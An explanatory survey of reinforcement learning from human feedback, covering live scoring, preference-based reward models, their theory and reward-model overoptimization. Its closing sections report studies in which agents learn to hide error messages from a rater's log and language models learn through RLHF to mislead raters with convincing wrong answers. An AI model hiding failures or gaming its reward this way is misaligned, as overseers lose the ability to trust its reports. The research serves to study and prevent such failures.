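Feedback is also hard to give when the decisive mistake comes long before its effect. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, so their overseers needed no skill at the games. But in Pong, the critical error may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, and only someone who understands the game would notice it.

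Metz and colleagues therefore argue that a record of human feedback should include the circumstances in which it was given, such as what the person knew, how tired they were and what the screen showed them. Without this information, a program has to treat a tired beginner's guess like an expert's considered judgement.

### A score from a hovering mouse

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried to make live feedback easier to give. The trainer moves the mouse over a window to set a score between −1 and +1, which allows for degrees of approval. The program reads the score at every decision, so the trainer doesn't have to press a button at the right moment. But if the trainer looks away, a mouse left in the window would presumably keep giving the last score, whereas an unpressed button gives none.

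The program assumes a fixed delay of 2 seconds in one game and 1 second in the other two. The researchers chose these values by trying the games themselves and used them for everyone.

The agent adds the trainer's score to the environment reward at each step:

rₜ = rₜ(human) + rₜ(environment)

It then learns with DDPG, a standard algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range, and a discount factor of 0.99. Earlier agents paced in front of the goal because they added up approval at such a high discount factor. In two of the three games, however, the environment also subtracts 1 point per step. If the human score never exceeds +1, praise can at best cancel this penalty, so no loop can produce a net gain.

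The agents learned from images in all three games:

- **Bowling.** The agent chooses where to release the ball, how far it rolls before it turns, and in which direction. It earns a point for each pin.
- **Find Treasure.** The agent searches a maze, seeing only the parts it has already explored. It earns 10 points for reaching the treasure, and an attempt lasts at most 15 seconds.
- **Hide-and-Seek.** The agent chases an opponent through a maze. The opponent follows a fixed program and runs away when the agent is close. The rewards and time limit are the same as in Find Treasure.

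Fifty adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithms each guided an agent for 10 minutes per game. During that time, a second network learned to predict their scores, and its predictions then replaced their feedback for another 10 minutes of training. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with DDPG and another standard algorithm, which both learned from the environment reward alone, and with a version of Deep TAMER that they had adapted to continuous actions.

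In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of DDPG without human feedback, and GUIDE reached the same level in half the training time. Zhang and colleagues do not present the 30-point gain as an average over all 50 trainers. They report only that this average beat ordinary reinforcement learning by "a large margin." The average was also up to 40 points above Deep TAMER's success rate.

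Feedback seems to have helped partly by making the agents explore. After only two minutes of feedback in Find Treasure, agents guided by 15 selected trainers uncovered the maze faster than DDPG agents. Later in training, both groups explored at about the same rate.

GUIDE shows that untrained people can give useful live feedback in tasks harder than Tetris or a small grid. But each attempt lasted only 15 seconds, and mistakes soon had visible consequences. Trainers and agents saw similar images, so the study hardly tested what happens when the trainer sees less than the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only moderately complex tasks.

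The GUIDE experiments also included DDPG trained with a reward that an expert had designed for the mazes. This reward encouraged the agent to explore until the target came into view, and then to get closer to it. It was meant as an upper limit on what feedback could achieve, because it had no noise or delay. GUIDE came close to this limit but did not reach it. Where someone can write such a reward, the 10 minutes of human attention may be unnecessary. In a simulator, an extra 10 minutes of computation may also cost less than 10 minutes of a person's time. GUIDE's faster learning therefore matters more for real robots, whose experience cannot be sped up.

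### Differences between trainers

Most earlier studies of live training had fewer than ten trainers, sometimes the designers themselves, so they showed little about how much trainers differ. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) describes the software platform that GUIDE runs on. The platform can run many sessions at once, which made it possible to test 50 people within a week, for about 40 minutes each.

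Before training agents with the adapted Deep TAMER, the participants took six short tests of abilities such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 people with the best test scores trained better agents than the group as a whole, most clearly in Find Treasure. People with faster reactions trained better agents in Hide-and-Seek, where the situation changes quickly. Still, the adapted Deep TAMER did no better in Hide-and-Seek than reinforcement learning without human feedback.

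In GUIDE, too, the trainers with the 15 highest test scores produced better agents, and the two tests involving shapes were the best predictors. With six tests and three games, some correlations could appear by chance, and the CREW researchers drew no general conclusion from theirs. A fixed delay may also put some people at a disadvantage. If someone takes 1.5 seconds to respond and the program is set for 1 second, each score is assigned to what the agent did half a second after the behaviour the person was scoring.

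People can also disagree with the task's measure of success. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded behaviour in simulated tasks. They often gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned similar environment returns, which simulated raters did not do. Some of these differences may have come from preferences that the reward ignored, and others from inconsistency, but it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

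### Standards that change during a session

The network that replaces the trainer in GUIDE learns to predict the trainer's score for each piece of behaviour, which assumes that a score means the same thing throughout the session. But in *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) searched GUIDE's recordings for nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart and found that the same trainer had often given them very different scores. They believe that trainers approve of any exploration at first and later expect the agent to go straight to the target.

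This fits the evidence that people judge an agent against its current behaviour, but the recordings don't prove that their standards rose steadily. Lapses of attention or late mouse movements would also make the scores inconsistent. The inconsistency was less obvious in Bowling, where the agent has less to explore.

A simple example shows how rising standards could mislead the network. Suppose a trainer always prefers heading for the treasure to wandering, but gives both lower scores later in the session. Early on, the agent mostly wanders, and later it mostly heads for the treasure:

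| Behaviour | Early scores | Late scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 9 scores of 0.3 | 1 score of −0.3 | 0.24 |
| Heading for the treasure | 1 score of 0.7 | 9 scores of 0.1 | 0.16 |

A network that predicts the average score would rate wandering higher, even though the trainer preferred heading for the treasure at every point in the session.

Ji and Chen therefore compare only scores given at about the same time. They take a window of ten consecutive scores, which covers 5 seconds, and form all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on GUIDE's scale), the pair counts as a tie, so that tiny mouse movements don't become preferences. A network then learns from these preferences instead of the raw scores. In the example, every comparison within a window would favour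 heading for the treasure.

To deal with differences between people, Ji and Chen also train a separate network for each of the 50 trainers and have all 50 vote on every pair. The new label is the share of networks that prefer one behaviour, so it would be 0.8 if 40 of the 50 preferred it. A final network learns from these labels.

Ji and Chen reused GUIDE's recordings, so no new trainers took part. The agents continued from the point at which their trainers had stopped, with another 15 minutes of training in Bowling and 50 in each maze. (Ji and Chen give the length of the human feedback in Bowling as 5 minutes, while GUIDE gives 10 for every game.)

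Comparing scores within short windows beat GUIDE's original method in all three games when feedback came from the 15 trainers who had scored best on the ability tests. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen attribute this to the agent still relying on one person's feedback, which exposes it to that person's errors. Voting gave the best results in every game and worked about as well with all 50 trainers as with the selected 15.

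In both mazes, the agents trained with voting outperformed those trained with the expert's reward, so that reward was not an upper limit on performance. This may be because the expert's reward is given for getting closer to the target, while the route through a maze sometimes leads away from it. The trainers' combined judgement could allow for such detours.

Training one network on everyone's pooled comparisons worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes, where people's labels for similar behaviour conflicted more. Voting helps because one person's lapses are unlikely to coincide with everyone else's, but it would not correct an error that most trainers share. Voting also requires much more human time, since 50 people giving 10 minutes each provide more than eight hours of feedback for each maze. Ji and Chen used the same window and tie margin for everyone, although they suggest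 that a short warm-up could find better settings for each person.

### Reading judgements from brain activity

Some researchers want to collect feedback without the trainer having to press or move anything. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record this response through electrodes on the scalp, and a trained network, the decoder, can estimate the probability p that the person has just seen an error. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) added a reward of 1 − p to the environment reward.

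Their agent controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting four other objects. The EEG data came from 12 people. For most of them, the decoder correctly classified 70% to 90% of the recordings, but for some it did little better than chance. The table shows how often the agents succeeded in the last third of training:

| Reward | Success rate |
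|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% |
| The same, plus decoded EEG | 39% |
| The same, plus an engineered reward for following a good path | 54% |

The results varied widely between runs, and for some of the 12 people the EEG version earned higher returns than the engineered reward. But Kim and colleagues took the recordings from an earlier experiment in which people watched a different robot, so nobody was reacting to the arm that was learning. The results therefore suggest that an agent can learn from a signal as noisy as decoded EEG. They do not show whether people watching this arm would have produced a useful signal.

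Even a fairly accurate decoder can raise many false alarms if the robot seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80% of errors and 80% of correct actions, and 50 of a robot's 1,000 actions are errors. The decoder will detect 40 of the errors but will flag 190 of the 950 correct actions, so only about one alarm in six will be real. That share will fall further as the robot makes fewer errors.

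Results also depend on how much weight the agent gives the EEG reward. Kim and colleagues tried three weights and got the best results with the highest. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) tested a simulated arm with seven joints that had to reach past obstacles. EEG feedback sped up learning, but only some weights gave a higher success rate than the sparse environment reward alone. Learning was consistently faster when the researchers used the best weight for every participant, but they had picked that weight by comparing results, so a new user might gain less. EEG feedback also doesn't reduce the hours of watching, because the brain can only respond to mistakes that the person sees.

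## Can a model of human judgement stand in for the human?

With a reward model, a person judges a small sample of behaviour, and the agent trains on the model's predictions of those judgements for as long as it needs. GUIDE imitates its trainers this way. Most reward models learn from people's preferences between recordings instead of live scores, so the rater doesn't have to keep up with the agent or decide what a score of 0.3 means.

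### From a choice to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with the following loop:

1. The agent acts in the environment without seeing the environment's own reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a rater.
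3. The rater picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
4. The program adjusts the reward model, r̂, so that its rewards explain the choices so far.
5. The agent trains on the rewards from r̂ with an ordinary policy gradient algorithm, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

The steps run side by side, so the agent never waits for the rater.

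Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players. The program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip to get the totals R_A and R_B. The probability that the rater prefers clip A is then:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

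If the totals are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either clip. If A's total is higher by 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives over 99%.

Suppose clip A shows the agent in the five-cell corridor stepping right from cell 2 to cell 4, and clip B shows it stepping left from cell 4 to cell 2. The reward model starts with 0 for every step, so it gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. The rater picks A. An update with a step size of 1 raises the reward for each step in A and lowers it for each step in B by the model's error, 1 − 0.5. Each step in A then has a reward of 0.5, and each step in B has −0.5. The clips' total rewards differ by 2, so the model would give A an 88% chance. A's two steps still have the same reward, whichever one the rater liked, but comparisons with other clips will separate them.

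Comparisons don't determine whether a constant should be added to every reward. If the program added 0.6 to the reward for each step, both totals would rise by 1.2 and every prediction would stay the same. But a step right would then earn 1.1 and a step left 0.1, so an agent could collect reward for ever by pacing in front of the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the end of each episode from the agent, which turned the games into continuing tasks, where such a constant makes no difference. They also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero.

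The program also allowed for unreliable raters by treating each one as answering at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of any choice never exceeded 95%. To avoid wasting questions, it trained three reward models on different samples of the raters' choices and showed raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

### Five hours of human time

Contractors made most of the comparisons, working from a one- or two-sentence description of the task and taking three to five seconds for each comparison. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On Atari, 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, covered at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.6% of a 50-million-step training run.

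Christiano and colleagues scored the agents on the true reward, which the agents never received in training. They also trained agents with a simulated rater, a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward is also higher for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

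The Atari games were harder:

| Game | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Simulated comparisons matched it or came close |
| Seaquest | Simulated comparisons nearly reached it, but more slowly |
| Qbert | The same with simulated comparisons, but with human ones the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated comparisons never matched it, though the agents improved a lot |
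| Enduro | Human comparisons beat it |

In most games, human choices were as useful as the same number of simulated ones or slightly less so, and often about as useful as 40% fewer simulated ones. Human feedback may have worked badly in Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing. Human choices beat simulated ones in Enduro, a racing game in which an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car and so rarely scores. The raters favoured any progress towards passing, which gave the agent partial credit. Human choices also did better on a task with a four-legged robot, where raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so some of these differences could be due to luck.

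The method matters most for tasks that have no existing reward function. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips using 900 human comparisons, made in under an hour. They also trained a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars, although the game rewards passing them.

Raters have to keep comparing clips of the agent's behavior as the agent changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Comparing clips also worked much better than comparing single frames, since raters needed time to understand what they were seeing. On some tasks, agents learned better from random pairs than from pairs picked by the study's selection method.

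A reward model also can't guide an agent to states that neither the agent nor the rater has seen. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore trained agents on expert demonstrations before using comparisons, which let them learn games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

### Marking progress within a single recording

Comparisons work best when the two clips are alike. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where a person gives instructions and asks questions. Two five-minute sessions could involve different rooms, conversations and tasks, so choosing the better one would make little sense.

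Raters instead watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bath, they might mark picking it up as progress and dropping it as an error. Each mark works as a comparison between two moments in the same session. A progress mark between times t₁ and t₂ means that the rater prefers the situation at t₂, and an error mark means the reverse. The network learns a utility U for everything that has happened so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward at each step is the change in utility:

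rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

These rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. An agent that drops the roll and picks it up again therefore gains nothing, as long as the model gives the same utility before and after. A trainer who praised each pick-up would have rewarded the agent every time.

The agent first learned to imitate people and kept doing so during reinforcement learning. It practised on recorded instructions because live practice would have needed too many people, so it couldn't learn to ask a question and use the answer. In live five-minute sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, which was 93% of the success rate for people in the same role (Abramson and colleagues also give this relative figure as 92%). It did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone, especially at moving and handling objects.

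They also trained an agent on coded rewards for six simple test tasks, such as putting one named object next to another. It did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave it instructions in their own words. The coded rewards measured success accurately but covered only a small part of what people asked for.

This approach needed far more human work than the Atari experiments did. Raters made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 sessions, or roughly 30,000 hours of recordings. To improve the agent at building towers, Abramson and colleagues collected and marked 55,000 sessions, retrained the agent, and then did the same with 66,000 more. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people on a test of that task.

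The model also learns the raters' short-term focus. Raters may mark only what is easy to judge in the moment, and every mark counts equally. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent could avoid a step that raters often mark as an error, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

### Comparing pieces of text

A language model can easily produce two answers to the same request, so comparison is simpler than in the Playhouse. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* applies the same steps to summaries. People compared summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a language model learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People judged the resulting summaries significantly better, even on kinds of text not covered in training.

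Agreement between raters limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured agreement on summaries from a model that had not yet been trained against the reward model. Two raters agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, while the reward model agreed with a rater on 69.7%. A rule that always picked the longer summary agreed with a rater on 56.9%. For summaries like these, the reward model could stand in for a rater almost as well as another rater could.

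### Asking only when the candidates disagree

Christiano and colleagues found that a few thousand answers could support millions of steps. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved when this is possible in general. They put an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far, along with one reference run made by acting at random. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new run, the interface does the following:

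1. It asks every candidate how much better or worse the new run is than the reference run.
2. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns one of their answers and leaves the person alone.
3. If they disagree, it asks the person to compare the two runs many times, and works out the reward difference from the share of choices for each.
4. It removes the candidates that no longer fit and returns the new estimate.

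Suppose two candidate reward functions remain for the corridor. One gives 1 for reaching the goal, and the other gives −1 for every step. The reference run reached the goal in six steps. If the new run also took six, the difference in total reward is 0 under both candidates, so the interface doesn't query the person. If it took four, the difference is still 0 under the first candidate but +2 under the second, so the interface queries the person.

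The agent then needs no more experience than it would with a true reward. The number of comparisons is at most about

d² / (α²ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is the error in the reward that the learning algorithm can tolerate, and α measures how clearly choices reveal reward differences. The complexity of the reward, d, is roughly the number of runs whose rewards could still come as a surprise after seeing the others. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d grows about in line with the number of features, so doubling the features needs about four times as many comparisons. The length of training doesn't appear in the formula.

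The proof makes several assumptions about the reward and the person:

- The true reward is among the candidates.
- The chance that a person prefers one run depends only on the difference in reward, through a curve that the designer knows.
- The curve keeps rising with a slope of at least α, however large the difference.
- Repeated answers to the same question are independent.

Real raters are unlikely to meet the last condition, because they tend to repeat their mistakes. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about people ranking several copies of the same two items.

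A small slope can also make the bound enormous. On the Bradley-Terry curve, the slope is 0.25 when two runs are equally good but only 0.0066 when their rewards differ by 5. The formula divides by α², so the bound on the number of comparisons is about 1,400 times as large when differences reach 5 as when they stay close to 0. For a difference of 10, the factor is about 30 million. A skilled agent's run will nearly always beat a random reference run, so comparing the two gives almost no information about how good the new run is.

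### What perfect consistency hides

A rater who never makes a mistake provides less information than one who sometimes does. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with a task that has three possible endings. The rater always prefers the best to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. The agent can choose the middle ending for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. Two reward functions fit the rater's choices perfectly:

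| Reward function | Best ending | Middle ending | Worst ending | Average for the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The agent should play safe under the first function and gamble under the second. More comparisons between endings, however many, would not settle the question, because the answers show only the order. If a rater picked the worse ending 27% of the time, however, the Bradley-Terry formula would imply that the two rewards differ by about 1.

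Mistakes help only if the designer knows how their frequency depends on the reward difference. Wang and colleagues' other impossibility result concerns a rater who prefers the best ending to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%. On the Bradley-Terry curve, the best ending is then worth 0.847 more than the middle one and the worst 1.386 less. On a different curve that fits the same percentages, the differences are 0.2 and 0.3. If the gamble has a 61% chance of the best ending and a 39% chance of the worst, the Bradley-Terry rewards slightly favour playing safe and the others slightly favour gambling. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, but playing safe would then be better on both curves.)

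People's preferences may also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can represent such preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest looking instead for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that raters would prefer to any other policy at least half the time. An agent can learn such a policy by playing a game against a copy of itself, with the rater's choices deciding who wins.

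### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley-Terry formula is usually applied to the sum of rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. They propose a measure called regret, which is the return that the agent gave up during the clip by not playing as well as possible. If chance plays no part in the task, it is:

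regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

V* is the value of a state under the best policy. Suppose every step in the corridor costs 1 and nothing is discounted:

| Clip | Sum of rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Right twice, from cell 1 to cell 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Left twice, from cell 3 to cell 1 | −2 | 4 |

People should choose each clip half the time if they compare sums, but they should choose the steps to the right 98% of the time if they compare regret using the same curve. Two clips from the middle of a chess game also have equal sums, even if one shows a player blundering away the queen.

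To test this, Knox and colleagues had people guide a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid and then compare short clips. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and there were smaller gains and costs along the way. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. Prediction error (lower is better) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The summed-reward and regret models therefore gave people's actual choices typical probabilities of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret explained the choices better, but they remained hard to predict.

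The difference mattered most when there was little data. With about 18 to 90 choices, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with summed reward. With about 180 or more, both models always did. Summed reward had an advantage in this comparison, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips specifically to help it. Without those clips, summed reward produced policies worse than acting at random.

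A model based on regret assumes that people can recognise the best play. It also requires the program to estimate the best policy for every reward function it considers, which was manageable in a small grid but would take a lot of computation in a large environment.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes that they add up rewards. The program then learns the advantage of each action under the best policy. In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, a step right has an advantage of 0 and a step left from cells 2 to 4 has an advantage of −2. An agent that maximises the sum of these numbers still walks to the goal, because every lap of pacing adds −2. But comparisons of equally long clips can't rule out that the program adds a constant to every step, and if that constant is more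 than 1, pacing is rewarded again.

The instructions raters receive may influence which rule they follow. Christiano and colleagues told raters to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they had seen, which encourages them to add up rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether researchers can deliberately lead people to judge by summed reward or by regret.

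### Scores and ratings

A comparison shows which of two clips is better but not whether either is good. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a human score from 0 to K − 1 at the end of each episode. A person who can't say how much each movement in stacking books is worth can still judge the finished shelf. The score can depend on the whole episode, including the order of events.

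Elahi and colleagues' algorithm estimates the probability of each score from features of the episode. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty, which encourages the agent to try behaviour that might score well. They prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve the average shortfall per episode. However, the algorithm requires advance knowledge of how actions change the environment and which features matter. They tested it in simulated grids.

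*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* has people put each recording into a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". If ten recordings fall into classes of three, three and four, the ratings order 33 of the 45 possible pairs, whereas ten separate comparisons would order at most ten. But the rater has to apply the same standard to all ten recordings.

The method, called R4, uses only the order of the classes. It takes one recording from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and measures how far the ranks are from the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Unlike an earlier method, R4 doesn't push all recordings in a class towards the same return. If the ratings contain no mistakes, R4's solutions are exactly the reward functions that put the classes in the right order.

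R4 did better than the earlier rating method with ratings from the eight human participants, who found that rating took little effort. But the proof assumes noise-free ratings, and the participants' ratings were noisy. In simulated tests where feedback continued as the agent learned, R4 allows standards to change by starting with several classes for poor behaviour and merging them as the agent improves.

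### Training against the model too hard

A reward model is most accurate on behaviour similar to what people have judged. Training an agent to maximise the model's score will favour behaviour that the model scores too highly, and this behaviour may be very different from anything a person has seen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this affects language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

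"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on most of these labels. A language model was then trained to raise a small model's score, while the large model's score served as the measure of true quality. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

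Gao and colleagues tracked how far the language model's answers had moved from where they started. Their measure, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard way to measure the difference between two probability distributions. They tested two kinds of optimisation. In "best of n", the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other kind was reinforcement learning with PPO. The true score R followed these curves:

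Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α represents the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly it turns to harm. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
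| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

Random errors explain part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the small model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both vary by the same amount. When an answer scores unusually high, on average half of the excess comes from quality and half from noise. With ordinary noise of this kind, choosing higher scores would still improve true quality, only more slowly. A fall in quality must have another cause, such as a type of answer that the model consistently overrates. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes examples from language models, including long, confident answers that are no more helpful and rare words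 that happen to trigger high scores.

The large model was itself a stand-in for people, and its judgements always matched its own standard. Human raters are inconsistent, and an agent may learn to mislead them, so the curves could differ with real people.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. In their tests, this worked like stopping training early. It slowed the movement but didn't improve the true score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

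Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of their results, as judged by another language model, rises and then falls along the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

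Fresh judgements address the cause more directly, because they train the reward model on the behaviour that the agent has started to exploit. This is why the Pong agents needed new comparisons throughout training. The version of R4 with continuing feedback collects many ratings at first and fewer later, and selects some behaviour for rating because the reward model scores it highly.

Developers can also limit how much the agent trains against the reward model. For the final DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, Guo and colleagues used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

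## What do people misjudge when the task is complex?

New judgements keep a reward model up to date, but they improve it only if they are accurate. On a complex task, a rater may not see what the agent did, may see all of it and still not know whether it is right, or may approve it before anyone knows the consequences. These three failures tend to favour the same behaviour every time, so an agent can learn to produce it, whereas slow reactions and tiredness cause scattered errors that partly cancel out.

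### The error message that nobody sees

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what happens, such as a log file. From the observations o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each possible course of events s. The rater then judges the run by its average return under that belief:

apparent return = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

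Here G(s) is the true return. A reward model trained on this rater's comparisons learns the apparent return, so the agent learns to produce runs that look good.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. It can also add a command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. With a penalty of 1 for hiding an error, the returns are:

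| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| Agent stopped | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA failed, error reported | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 |

The log looks the same whether the agent stops or hides a failure. Suppose the rater thinks such a log has a 20% chance of concealing a failure. The rater then estimates its return as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, while a reported failure gets −4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater would prefer the hidden failure to the reported one 98% of the time, although the hidden failure's actual return is −5.

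If half of all CUDA installations succeed, the agent's three options compare as follows:

| What the agent does after the drivers | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −0.2 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The agent therefore learns to hide its errors. Reporting an error looks better than hiding it only when the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding. Here, that threshold is 83%.

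A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop, but the rater is 90% sure that a short log means the agent hid a failure. Stopping then has an apparent return of −4.4, while trying and reporting the result averages −2.5. The agent therefore does best by attempting an installation that will probably fail, because reporting the result shows the rater that it hid nothing.

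Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and call hiding errors "deceptive inflation". They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults.

Experiments with a simulated rater tested the theory. In the CUDA example, the agent switched between hiding errors and reporting them exactly where the formula predicts. Given the rater's true beliefs, the learning program found the best policy in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed, though one of the three was luck. In the fourth, the program could not learn how the rater valued a success with error messages switched off, because that success produced the same log as an ordinary one. The method requires someone to write down the rater's beliefs, which would be hard to do for a real person reading thousands of lines.

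People sometimes trust incomplete logs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised a web-browsing agent. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the browser showed only two. This was probably an ordinary mistake, since nobody had trained the agent to mislead that participant, but training on such approvals would still reward it.

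### Wrong answers that convince

Raters can also go wrong with the whole answer in front of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes this more likely. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** A language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer.
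- **Programming.** A language model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The 10 raters, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own.

For each task, raters judged outputs for 250 questions from the models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which model had produced each output. They earned more for correct decisions. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

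| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. After training on judgements of similar arguments, raters would have done better by tossing a coin.

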